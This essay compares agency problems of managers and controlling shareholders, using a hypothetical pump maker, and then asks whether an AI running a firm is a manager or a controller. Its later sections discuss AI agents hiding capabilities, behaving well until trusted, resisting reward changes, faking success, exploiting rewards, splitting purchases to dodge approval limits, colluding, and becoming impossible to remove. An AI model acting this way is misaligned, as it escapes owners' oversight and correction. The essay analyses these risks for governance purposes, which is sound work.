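Gilson also complained that research had looked almost exclusively at the financial benefits of control. A family may value nonfinancial benefits, such as running the town's largest employer or having its name on the product, and these need not cost the other shareholders anything.

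Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, by contrast, argued in 2016 that secure control lets an entrepreneur carry out a plan whose worth she cannot prove to investors, because they lack her knowledge or simply disagree. If they could dismiss her, they might do so in the bad years before the plan pays off. If she is right, all the shareholders profit in proportion to their holdings. On this view, the law should stop a controller from taking money out of the company but should not let outsiders overrule her on how to run it.

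The argument from supervision is weakest for the controllers who do the most damage. The Lunds watch the chief executive because her waste costs them money. But at the top of a three-level pyramid, they lose only $125,000 when she wastes $1 million, and they may prefer a chief executive who is careless about castings. The chief executive is often a member of the family. Usually no other shareholder has enough votes to object either. In 75% of the controlled firms that La Porta and colleagues studied, no other shareholder had even 10% of the votes.

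The argument from vision justifies secure control over strategy but not overpaying for a foundry, so minority holders can accept it and still insist on approval votes and fairness review. But a controller with few cash-flow rights gains from making the firm bigger whether or not growth is profitable, and she will describe this as her vision too. Investors who could not assess the plan at the start may be no better able to tell when it has failed. Defenders can answer that investors knew this when they bought, and paid less for their shares. That answer works for risks investors could foresee, such as a founder's stubbornness, but less well for how her children will run the firm if they inherit control. By one count that Bebchuk and Hamdani cite, founders controlled 22% of the 2,000 largest American industrial firms, and heirs controlled 25%.

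## Why a remedy for one conflict can worsen the other

Most remedies for a wayward manager give shareholders more power, while most remedies for an abusive controller limit how the largest shareholder can use its power. A rule written for one conflict may therefore do nothing about the other, or make it worse.

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2009), in *The Elusive Quest for Global Governance Standards*, used this argument against the single scores by which investors and researchers compare how well companies or countries protect shareholders. They examined the Corporate Governance Quotient, a company rating from the advisory firm RiskMetrics, and two indices of countries' laws that more than a hundred academic studies had used. All three apply the same criteria to firms with scattered owners and firms with a controlling shareholder, although the two kinds differ in basic ways, including which conflict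 they face and how insiders profit from it. Outsiders can compete for control of a firm with scattered owners, but not if someone already holds a majority. Scattered owners also rarely assemble the majority of votes that a controller has from the start.

Takeover defences show the problem with a single score. Bebchuk and Hamdani explain that defences determine how exposed a widely held company is to hostile bids, but a company with a majority shareholder cannot receive a hostile bid. Suppose a rating gives 20 points out of 100 to companies without defences. If the Lunds control Alder, the company can gain those 20 points by dropping a poison pill that had no effect. If the rating agency cuts the award to 5 points, a widely held company whose managers have shut out every bidder loses only 5 points. Bebchuk and Hamdani therefore want a separate scoring system for each kind of firm. Manifest's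 *Beware of global governance conformance* quotes a warning that officials in countries where most companies have controllers "should be wary of global governance standards developed for US companies."

### Seven instruments in two kinds of firm

The comparison extends well beyond takeovers. The table assumes a controller with more than half the votes.

| Instrument | Effect with scattered owners | Effect with a majority controller |
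|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences | Shield managers from bidders who would replace them | Usually none, since no bidder can win control unless the controller sells |
| Contested board elections | Let challengers remove managers, if enough holders vote | Cannot change who wins |
| More shareholder voting power | Lets holders overrule managers | Lets the controller overrule directors who resist it |
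| Independent directors elected by all holders | Supervise managers for holders too small to do it | Owe their seats to the party they supervise |
| Executive pay tied to the share price | Gives managers a reason to raise the firm's value | Matters less, since the controller can dismiss a hired manager |
| Approval rules for related-party transactions | Stop self-dealing, but not waste or an easy life | Guard a main route by which value leaves the firm |
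| A duty on buyers of control to offer every holder the same price | Makes takeovers more expensive, which protects managers | Protects the minority from a worse controller, but blocks some good sales |

One of the defences in the first row is the staggered board, where only some of the directors stand for election each year. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, point out that it makes a hostile bidder wait at least a year and win two elections. It is easier to establish whom such a defence protects than whether it hurts shareholders. Critics think staggered boards protect bad managers and lower the firm's value, while defenders think they let directors hold out for a better price. In 2017 Martijn Cremers and Simone Sepe were still arguing about the evidence with Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

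Defences can also help the minority in a controlled firm. Goshen and Hamdani (2020) describe how the board of the broadcaster CBS tried to weaken its controlling shareholder, who held far more of the votes than of the equity. The board planned to give all holders a dividend of voting shares, which would have let the minority block a merger that the board thought harmful. In a firm with scattered owners, the power to dilute a large holder mainly protects managers.

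Board elections also matter to controllers, because electing the board is how they give orders. SpaceX's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed that only Elon Musk's own votes could remove him as chief executive. In a Reuters report on the Harvard Law School Program on Corporate Governance's *News & Media* page, Bebchuk calls this uncommon, because controllers normally rely on their power to replace the board. Outside shareholders still have some influence in controlled companies. In *Against All Odds*, Kastiel found a surprising number of hedge fund campaigns at such companies in the United States, although activism was usually thought to need dispersed ownership. Activists who cannot win the vote can still embarrass the controller or sue.

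It matters whom an independent director is independent of. A director who has never worked for Alder may still be a friend of the Lunds. Courts and lawmakers increasingly rely on independent directors to protect investors. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue that public investors should have a say in choosing some of these directors when a company has a controller. If ownership is scattered, all the directors already answer to public investors, at least in law, and a reserved board seat might only give one small group of investors a platform.

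A controlling owner may prevent excessive executive pay in some cases and cause it in others. Kastiel's *Executive Compensation in Controlled Companies* reports the conventional view that a controller has both the power and the incentive to prevent excessive pay. That is plausible when the Lunds hire a stranger as chief executive. But they may also overpay her for accepting their foundry's prices without complaint, since the minority bears half of her salary. If she is a Lund herself, her pay is a related-party transaction.

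*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Tunneling* notes that many people consider independent directors and the duty of loyalty insufficient safeguards in related-party transactions. The OECD now favours advance approval by minority shareholders, which Israel, Australia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Mexico and the securities regulators of the major Canadian provinces have adopted. The American debate is more about when approval by independent directors should be enough, the subject of Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025). When ownership is scattered and no large holder has an interest in the transaction, a majority-of-the-minority vote is almost the same as an ordinary shareholder vote, and small holders have just as little reason to read the voting documents.

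A sale of control can hurt the minority because, as the Open Casebook explains, the buyer may divert more value than the seller did, and may therefore be able to pay more. Suppose a rival pump maker offers the Lunds $60 million for their half of Alder, a stake worth $50 million at the market price. The rival plans to move $30 million of Alder's business to its own factories, which will leave Alder worth $70 million. The rival will then have shares worth $35 million and the $30 million it diverted, a profit of $5 million on the $60 million it paid. The minority's shares will fall from $50 million to $35 million.

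Under Europe's mandatory bid rule, the rival would have to offer the minority the same price as the Lunds. It would pay about $120 million for a company worth $100 million, so it would give up. But if Alder had scattered owners, the same rule would obstruct an investor who wanted a stake of perhaps 35% to replace bad managers, since the investor would need enough money to buy the whole company. Enriques, Gilson and Pacces (2014) would make the rule a default that companies could opt out of, which would let it fit each company's ownership. But in their plan, existing companies keep the current rules until their incumbents, whom takeover rules are supposed to discipline, decide otherwise.

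### A stronger vote at Alder

Suppose Alder has nine directors. Three stand for election each year, and shareholders cannot dismiss a director mid-term. A reform would let holders of a majority of the shares dismiss any or all of the directors at any time.

Before the Lunds arrive, the company aircraft would leave Alder's chief executive $150,000 better off, and losing her job would cost her $1.5 million. Under the old rules, a challenger needs two annual elections to win a majority of the board, so the chief executive sees a 4% chance of losing her job over the aircraft. Her expected loss is $60,000, so she takes it. If the reform raises the chance to 12%, her expected loss becomes $180,000 and she does without the aircraft, which saves the other shareholders $950,000.

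Now suppose the Lunds have recently bought 500,001 of the million shares. They elected three directors at their first annual meeting, but the other six predate the purchase and refuse to let Alder pay $20 million for the family's $12 million foundry. Under the old rules, the family has to wait for a second annual meeting before it can install a friendly majority. The reform lets it replace all six immediately and have Alder buy the foundry, which would cost the minority nearly $4 million. The other shareholders gain the same right, but the family can always outvote them. A court might later order the family to return the money, but the minority would have lost the directors who could have prevented the deal. Under the old rules, though, those directors would have delayed the family by only about a year. A vote in which the family's shares don't count would protect the minority for longer.

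Voting thresholds have the same double effect. Suppose a change to Alder's charter needs two-thirds of all the shares, or 666,667. The Lunds would need the votes of another 166,666 shares, so the minority would have a real chance to block them. If ownership were scattered, however, perhaps 700,000 shares would vote, including the chief executive's 50,000. If she opposed the change, it would fail even with every other vote in favor, because 650,000 votes are not enough. Lowering the threshold to half the shares would let the scattered owners overrule her, but it would also let the Lunds change the charter without the minority's support.

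### Restraining the people who supervise

In their survey, Becht, Bolton and Roell identify a fundamental dilemma. The law has to regulate large shareholders to protect small ones, but this regulation may give managers more discretion and more room for abuse. If a large shareholder can no longer profit from its position, it may stop supervising managers or sell its shares.

Suppose the Lunds overcharge Alder for castings, which costs the minority shareholders $300,000 a year, but the family's supervision gains them $500,000 a year. A new law then stops the overcharging. If the family stays and keeps supervising, the minority gains $300,000 a year. But if the family sells its shares to thousands of small investors, the minority also loses the supervision and ends up $200,000 a year worse off than before the law.

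The outcome depends on the family's stake and what supervision costs it. With half the shares, the Lunds save $500,000 a year of their own money by preventing the waste, so they should keep supervising without the castings as long as it costs them less than that. At the top of a three-level pyramid, they save only $125,000, so they are more likely to need the castings to make supervision worthwhile.

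The outcome also depends on how the controller is restrained. If minority shareholders must approve the foundry purchase, the Lunds can still dismiss a lazy chief executive, but a cap on the family's votes would make it harder to dismiss her. In *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma*, de Fontenay argues that beyond a certain point, more controller power may reduce shareholder value, but finds it "vexingly difficult" to say where that point lies. Rules that apply only to conflicted deals partly avoid this difficulty, because lawmakers do not have to decide how much power a controller should have overall.

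### Costs that owners cause

Jensen and Meckling's agency costs arise when someone else decides for the owners. Goshen and Squire's *Principal Costs* adds the losses that arise when owners decide for themselves. These principal costs include losses from honest mistakes as well as disloyalty. Investors may reject a good factory because they don't understand the pump business, or one of them may use its votes to enrich itself. In Goshen and Squire's theory, a firm's best governance structure minimises the sum of principal costs and agent costs, the losses managers cause when they have control.

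Suppose Alder's agent costs are $420,000 a year, and its shareholders decide to vote on every new plant. The votes reduce agent costs to $250,000, but the shareholders reject good projects, which costs them $400,000 a year. Owners who delegate may be avoiding such mistakes. Measuring only agent costs would show a saving of $170,000, even though total costs had risen from $420,000 to $650,000. Goshen and Squire attribute this error in measurement to scholars who want the law to force firms to give shareholders more control.

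The theory implies that reducing one conflict to zero is a poor goal, since the cheapest way to do so may be to hand all control to the other side. It is less useful for deciding what a given firm should do. Few firms can measure the projects that their owners would have wrongly rejected, so almost any arrangement can be defended as the cheapest, and a manager who dislikes supervision can always call it a principal cost. The argument is also more convincing for a structure that investors accepted when they bought their shares than for one that insiders imposed later.

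### Whether two categories are enough

Khanna (2009), in *Corporate Governance Ratings*, replied to Bebchuk and Hamdani in the same law review. According to the University of Pennsylvania Law Review's summary, he found "considerable support" for their distinction in evidence from established and emerging markets. He also asked whether it was the best way to organise the ratings, and proposed keeping the two main scores and adding subsidiary rankings for other important differences between firms or countries.

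This refinement is reasonable. A family that owns half of Alder directly and a family that controls it through a three-level pyramid both count as controllers, but only the second would take the aircraft. A holder with 30% of the votes may dominate every meeting and still lose control to a hostile bidder, so takeover defences would matter to that holder. Bebchuk and Hamdani allow for some of this by treating minority-stake controllers separately. But each added ranking leaves fewer firms to compare and gives the rater more choices to make. Also, evidence that the two kinds of firm differ does not by itself show that two scores predict investors' losses better than one.

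Anidjar (2019) goes further and argues that the distinction is no longer valid, because the traditional ownership structures have weakened in both Anglo-American and continental European countries. Anidjar proposes replacing it with rules that follow the actual balance of power between controlling and minority shareholders. But Pargendler (2020), in *Controlling Shareholders in the Twenty-First Century*, describes the rise of controlling shareholders in the American technology industry, whose controlled companies are now among the largest in the world. Anidjar's proposal also keeps the more useful part of the distinction, since applying a rule based on the balance of power still requires knowing who can outvote whom.

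### Four questions about a decision-maker

The comparison suggests four questions to ask about anyone who runs a firm that others own, whatever their title.

The first is whether the owners can remove the decision-maker. Musk has a manager's title at SpaceX but is protected from removal like a controlling owner. If the owners can remove the decision-maker, stronger voting rights and fewer takeover defences may help. Otherwise, they need protections that work while the decision-maker stays.

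The decision-maker's stake also matters. Controllers usually own at least some shares, but Bainbridge warns in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions* that Delaware's courts have widened their definition of a controller so far that it could include someone who owns no stock. Such a person would have *a* = 0 in the stake inequality, so only punishment or conscience would stop them from taking a benefit, however much it cost the firm.

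The two conflicts also differ in where value could go. A manager can take it as pay, perks or an easier life, while the Lunds can send it to their foundry. Approval rules for deals do little to stop a decision-maker who has no outside business and avoids hard work, and performance pay will not stop one who can make more by sending value to another company.

Finally, a board can approve deals in which the decision-maker has a conflict of interest only if the decision-maker did not choose the board's members and cannot replace them. Otherwise, the other owners or a court have to approve the deals, and they need enough information to tell a fair deal from an unfair one.

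## The case that an AI running a firm is a manager

Suppose Alder's chief executive retires and the board replaces her with an AI system. The system sets prices, signs supply contracts, decides which factories to build and recommends the dividend. Humans still hold all one million shares and elect the directors. Those who see this AI as a manager think the owners face the same problem they had with human executives, and that shareholders have had a long time to find remedies for it.

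Most of the differences between managers and controlling owners favour treating the AI as a manager. The board can dismiss it by ending a contract, without paying severance. It has no votes to resist with, whereas the old chief executive had 50,000. It owns no foundry that could overcharge Alder, and it does not choose the directors who supervise it. The owners can also record every step it takes, test copies of it, or have its developer retrain it, none of which they could do with her.

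The AI's stake is the exception. It has no shares (*a* = 0), so only the expected penalty *pL* can deter it from taking a benefit *B*. An AI has no use for a company aircraft, and *B* may be close to zero for most things that tempt people. But *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that AI agents have sometimes pursued a goal at their user's expense or hidden their capabilities, and concludes that delegating to them raises incentive problems like those of delegating to people.

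### What the law allows

American company law currently puts an AI in a manager's position or a lower one. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of a board and requires each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors with or without cause, though by default they need cause if the directors' terms are staggered. An AI at Alder therefore could not vote at a board meeting, but it could advise the directors or act on authority that they gave it and could take back.

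In 2014 a venture capital firm claimed to have appointed a program called Vital to its board. Business Law Today explains that Vital sifted through drug research and advised on investments but had no vote, and that a Delaware company could not have made it a director. It also warns boards against delegating their essential management functions and relying solely on AI.

It is less clear whether officers, such as a chief executive, must be human. Nevada expressly requires it, while Delaware does not and leaves their selection to the bylaws or the board. Under California's code, "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. Courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition, so a "President AI" may be possible there, according to the National Law Review.

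Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, or any other person whose expertise they reasonably trust and whom the company chose with care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) reconsiders this protection for boards that take advice from algorithms. Software is almost certainly not an employee and may not count as a "person", so directors could have a weaker defence if they approved a factory on an AI's advice than if they had asked a consultant, which would give them a reason to check the AI's work.

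Some writers want to lift the ban on AI directors. Daeenabi (*Beyond Human Oversight*, 2025) argues that AI directors could help companies in ways that humans cannot, and that the usual justifications for the ban fail. Kelley (*Codifying Command*, 2026) would give AI systems seats beside human directors and full decision-making authority. Until legislatures allow this, Kelley suggests using powers of attorney, placing the AI inside a legal entity, or amending the bylaws to delegate decisions to it.

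These proposals would give an AI more power without making it a controller, provided shareholders could remove an AI director like any other. But they would weaken the safeguard of personal liability, because an AI with no property could not repay what it took, as a court can order a disloyal human director to do. Kelley acknowledges that liability rules presuppose human accountability. Someone else, perhaps the developer, would have to guarantee the AI's promises.

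### What an agent earns because nobody can watch it

An agent may earn more than the minimum it would have accepted for the work if the owner cannot monitor or punish it perfectly. Economists call the excess an agency rent. The size of this rent helps determine whether an AI manager would be expensive or dangerous.

Alder hires an agent to win a contract, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars. If the agent makes an effort, it succeeds with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, it succeeds with probability 0.5. Effort costs the agent 3. Alder sees whether the agent won the contract but not how hard it tried, and the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. Alder therefore pays nothing for failure and some wage *w* for success. The agent makes the effort only if

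0.8*w* − 3 ≥ 0.5*w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 10. At that wage the agent expects to receive 0.8 × 10 = 8. After subtracting the cost of effort, it keeps a rent of 5. If Alder could see the effort, it would simply pay 3 for it and the rent would be zero.

The rent causes a second loss. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.3, so it creates value whenever the contract is worth more than 10 to Alder. But inducing effort costs Alder 8 in expected pay, so it is worthwhile to Alder only if the contract is worth more than about 26.7. If the contract is worth 20, Alder does better to pay nothing and accept the lower chance of success, and the gain from effort is lost.

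The agent earns a rent only because its punishment is limited. If Alder could pay the agent 5 for success and fine it 5 for failure, the agent would still gain 10 by succeeding rather than failing, but its expected pay would be only 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which would eliminate the rent. An AI that owns nothing cannot pay a fine, so it resembles a poor employee more than a rich one here. It may not want money either, but computing power or freedom to pursue some other task could replace pay in the calculation.

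### Whether cleverer agents are worse

Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) is the best-known attempt to draw a reassuring conclusion from this kind of economics. Hanson, an economist, was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described humans gradually losing control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. In Christiano's account, investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an impact.

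Hanson read this as a prediction that agency rents and failures would grow so fast with AI ability that people would end up worse off. He thought it more plausible that rents and failures would grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If a more capable agent doubles what the owners produce, the owners may lose twice as much to it but still come out ahead. Economists have found that agency relations get harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when agents are unusual enough to be difficult to replace, and when they can coordinate. He argued that economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents already, who typically earn modest rents.

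He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent. He therefore put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. Even if they were right, he saw little point in trying to solve the problem long before anyone knew its details.

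The worked case supports part of this. Its agent already calculates perfectly, so better calculation would change nothing. If greater ability raises the chance of success with effort from 0.8 to 0.9, the necessary wage falls to 7.5 and the rent to 3.75. But if it also raises the chance of success without effort from 0.5 to 0.7, the wage must rise to 15, and the rent more than doubles to 10.5. The theory therefore has no general result for more intelligent agents, because the effect depends on how intelligence changes the chances of success with and without effort.

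Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in settings where strong institutions punish flagrant abuse. Hanson's conclusion therefore assumes that institutions or rivals can restrain AI agents too, and Armstrong did not think people could count on that.

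A list of deposed kings leaves out the children who grew up and ruled, so it can't show how often regents betray their wards. A fair test would also compare child rulers with adult ones, because adults lose thrones to their advisers too. Still, the examples show that the worst outcome depends on who can punish the agent, which the models usually take as given.

Besides taking punishment for granted, the standard models assume that the agent is perfectly rational, and usually that the principal is too, so they rarely describe an agent cleverer than its supervisor. They also tend to assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. If the agent in the worked case had a third option that Alder has not thought of, making any failure look like a success at a cost of 1, it would earn 9 by faking and only 5 by working. Alder would pay 10 every time and win no more contracts than it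 would with an idle agent. The model can show what follows from such an option, but not whether a real AI will find one.

Rents may also be the wrong measure of the harm. Christiano has said that his scenario does not require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and later use the accumulated influence against human interests, just as an employee could save an ordinary salary and spend it on a weapon. A model of wages and effort leaves out what the agent does with its earnings.

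Hanson's side can reasonably answer some of these objections by pointing out that every theory simplifies, and that firms delegate profitably even though human employers are often unaware of what their employees could do. If courts could not hold AI systems to their terms, firms would presumably notice and stop using them. This answer works well if AI systems fail early and in small ways, while the owners can still withdraw, but it is much less comforting if the owners cannot undo the first serious failure.

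Some evidence from outside economics also counts against the claim that cleverness is harmless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a 2022 finding by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that more capable AI agents often exploited badly specified rewards. They scored higher than weaker agents on the measure their designers had written down, but lower on what the designers wanted. Hanson was right that cleverer agents are not automatically worse, but his argument offers the owners of an AI-run firm little reassurance unless they can notice and stop abuse.

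### Instructions with gaps

Owners cannot write down everything they want from a manager. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this difficulty with the problem of specifying rewards for an AI. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every case, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Rewards for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons, so better engineering alone will not remove them.

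Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Its reward counts only the boxes, so when someone later puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. She knows that a court, an employer or her neighbours would hold the breakage against her, and she might also feel guilty.

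Fiduciary duty fills the gaps in a chief executive's contract in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an aligned AI would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. An AI that has learned from a great deal of human writing can probably make these predictions fairly well. But it could know that shareholders would object to a deal and still give their objection no weight, and it cannot fear bankruptcy or disgrace as a person does.

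Correcting the instructions later may also be difficult. When people renegotiate a contract because circumstances have changed, the agent may demand payment for agreeing to new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a sufficiently strategic AI might likewise resist a change to its reward unless its owners somehow compensated it. Such resistance would fit poorly with the manager view, because a manager is supposed to take new instructions from the board.

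### AI agents in recent economic models

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the principal-agent model to AI and separates two things that the principal may be unable to see. Before deployment, the AI may conceal what kind of system it is, for example by behaving well until it has earned more freedom. Economists call this adverse selection. After deployment, it may conceal what it does, which they call moral hazard. Alder's board can address the first problem with tests before an appointment and the second with supervision afterwards.

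*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy of firms that humans own and AI agents help to run. Each agent divides its firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

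Market prices partly restrain the agents. When the agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable at the margin, which draws the agents back to it. This restraint weakens if diversion also makes a disaster more likely for all firms, since a disaster would reduce profits but would not affect the agents' scores. Under some conditions, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

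To gauge the scale of diversion, Pinter asked language models to suggest values for the model's parameters. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. Pinter acknowledges that these low figures mostly reflect the language models' assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how real AI agents behave. The more useful lesson for Alder is that prices can restrain an AI manager only if the manager gives some weight to the firm's profit.

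### The manager's remedies applied to an AI

If the AI is a manager, Alder's owners should be able to adapt the methods that work on human managers. The owners would have to check the conditions that each method depends on.

Boards have long tested candidates before appointing them, but they can test an AI much more thoroughly. A human candidate might be interviewed for a few days, while copies of an AI can be put through thousands of simulated negotiations. If the AI passes 1,000 tests without cheating, the board can be about 95% confident that it would cheat in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. At 10,000 decisions a year, that still allows up to 30 bad ones. The calculation fails if the AI can tell a test from real work, if the tests leave out the situations that tempt it, or if the developer changes the system afterwards. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and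 Morris, 2026) starts from the premise that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. An AI that designs a good pump in a test has therefore proved that it can, while one that fails may be holding back. Good intentions are harder to establish, because an AI with other aims could behave well for as long as the test lasts.

Independent monitoring reduces what the agent can gain by misbehaving. In the worked case, suppose an inspector detects half of all slacking, and an agent caught slacking gets nothing. The necessary wage falls from 10 to about 5.5 and the rent from 5 to about 1.4. Alder should buy the inspections if they cost less than the roughly 3.6 they save. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment with contracts for AI models. The agent's rent generally fell towards zero as inspection became more informative, but the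 principal had to pay for the inspection.

Rauba and colleagues point out that monitoring becomes impractical once a human needs longer to check a task than to perform it. Alder could use a second AI as the inspector, but how much that helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. If two inspectors each miss 10% of bad deals independently, both miss only 1%, but if they share the same blind spot, both miss the same 10% and the second inspector is useless. Pinter finds that in a simple one-sector economy, shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification would make people better off, although more verification without that shift might not.

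Human managers respond to pay, and the nearest equivalent for an AI is the reward that its developer uses in training. Pay leaves a manager's desires as they are and makes it profitable for her to serve the owners' interests, whereas training is meant to change what the agent pursues. If training succeeds, the owners may not need to pay a rent. In the worked case, training that reduced the agent's cost of effort from 3 to 0.6 would reduce the rent from 5 to 1.

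For this to work, the reward has to reflect what the owners want, and the AI has to keep behaving accordingly in situations it never met in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from contract theory that strong incentives for measurable work can draw effort away from work that nobody measures. An AI whose developer rewarded it only for Alder's quarterly profit might neglect safety checks on the pumps, so a weaker reward for profit could be better. Rewards offered after training raise a further difficulty, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) stresses this point and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it.

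Money may still influence the company that supplies the AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies agents who are paid according to the computation they use, and so have little reason to provide effort that the principal cannot see. It derives a better contract, which pays them a share of the results. Alder could use such a contract to make a supplier care about Alder's profits, but the supplier would then have to train the AI to care about them too.

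The board can also limit the AI's authority. It might let the system set pump prices but require human approval for any contract above $1 million, and give it no access to the bank account. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an AI agent's authority into the data it can see, the inferences it can draw, the tools it can use and the actions it can take. A company can limit each one separately. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) also treats access to tools, computing power and outside systems as under the principal's control, which gives the owners another way to control the AI besides pay and punishment.

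Such limits work only if the AI cannot change them or get around them, for example by splitting a $5 million purchase into six contracts. The humans who approve large decisions also need enough time and knowledge to refuse. If the AI sends the board 200 proposals a week, the directors will probably approve nearly all of them unread, and their formal authority will do little to restrain the AI. If they examine every proposal properly, Alder will be slower than its competitors and no longer an AI-run firm in any strong sense.

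The last remedy is competition from other AI managers. Alder could ask a second system to criticise the first one's plans, and give the second system the job if it did better. Bergemann and colleagues consider ways to encourage this, including linking several agents' rewards so that they compete and scoring each agent with help from its peers. But competition would not remove every rent. In the worked case, Alder should refuse a rival's offer to work for a wage of 9 instead of 10, because effort would then raise the rival's expected pay by only 2.7 and cost it 3, so the rival would not make the effort.

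Competition also requires a rival system that can take over without months of disruption and that neither colludes with the current system nor shares its defects. Pinter suggests that the ability to switch between AI providers, along with market prices, could discipline AI agents, but leaves open how far collusion among agents would undermine this. If two products ran on the same underlying model, Alder could switch suppliers and perhaps still have the same manager.

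## The case that an AI running a firm is a controller

An AI that Alder's owners cannot really replace is hard to describe as a manager. The Lunds are dangerous to the other shareholders because nobody can take away the power their votes give them. An AI could gain similar power by being indispensable, and shareholders would be just as unable to take it away. Humans could then own every share in Alder and still be in the same position as minority shareholders.

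None of the works that best support this view frames it in terms of controlling shareholders. The case therefore has to combine a proposal for AI-run companies that three scholars made for another reason, an argument about how owners lose power, and Delaware's rules on who counts as a controller.

An AI could be a controller even if no law forbids its removal. Suppose Alder's directors can dismiss the AI whenever they like, but replacing it would stop the factories for months and cost $30 million. If they expect the AI to divert $20 million over the coming years, they will probably keep it, because replacing it would cost more. Their right to dismiss it protects the owners only against diversions above $30 million. The AI would be an ordinary manager if replacing it cost nothing, and about as secure as the Lunds if replacing it cost more than the $100 million that Alder is worth.

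### A company that humans own and AIs run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) comes closest to a blueprint for such a firm. It aims to let courts identify which AI caused a harm, which is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, split up and disappear. In its opening story, a woman lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI comes to her door because one of the systems involved used a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which one.

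The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it can own property, make contracts and be sued.

The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. A public registry holds a matching code, so a bank or supplier can instantly check that a signature is genuine. The law treats anything signed with the key as the A-corp's act and ignores anything unsigned. The AI manager can therefore spend the company's money, make its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It can also issue tokens, which are limited permissions for other AI systems, and revoke them at any time. One token might let a system inspect a network but not change it, while another might let a system spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues call the master key's powers "owner" permissions, although humans own the company.

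They expect AI managers to look after the company's assets carefully, because an AI needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. A manager that gave broad powers to an AI with different goals could lose everything, and it could not sue, because the law would recognise only the A-corp. It would therefore share the key only with systems it trusted, and would audit the rest. Some managers would misjudge which systems to trust, and their companies would run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with fairly consistent goals, and courts could deter it by taking its property.

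Those goals would generally be the AI managers' own, and an owner has no reason to share them. The managers would look after the company's assets because the assets served those goals. Subordinate AIs might even be paid with permission to spend some of the company's resources as they liked. In company law, these are private benefits of control.

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp as a tool of liability, not as a way to expropriate shareholders. In their account, fines work because the managers are attached to the company's property. They also argue that AIs with a lawful way to accumulate assets would have less reason to go rogue, and would accumulate those assets where courts could see them. Even if all of that is true, the owners could do badly, because a manager that fears losing the company's money to a court may be equally reluctant to pay it out as dividends.

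### What the human owners keep

The registry would record who owns each A-corp, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could still hold an owner personally liable for giving the company too little capital, mixing its money with their own, or telling the AI to break the law.

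The owners' most important power is to take all the company's assets as dividends and wind it up. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might do this, since he will not naturally want the assets to serve an AI's private goals. If the company were doing well, he might instead let the AI use some of the assets as it wished, as a kind of salary.

An owner with that power would be in a stronger position than Alder's shareholders, who usually cannot require a dividend, and the AI would be less secure than an ordinary chief executive. But paying a dividend disposes of the company's assets, which under the proposal requires the key. If the AI holds the only key, the owner needs its signature to take his money out. The article describes no power to take the key back. It also rejects as unworkable for A-corps the usual chain of authority, in which shareholders elect directors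 who hire managers.

A legislature could easily close this gap by letting the owner keep a second master key, or by having the registry cancel the AI's key at his request. The AI would then be a manager whom he could dismiss in seconds. Without such a rule, it would be a controller in every respect except that it had no votes. A company with many owners would also need to decide who held the second key. If a majority of the shares decided, the Lunds would hold it, and Alder's other shareholders would again be subject to the Lunds' control.

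### Owners who lose ground slowly

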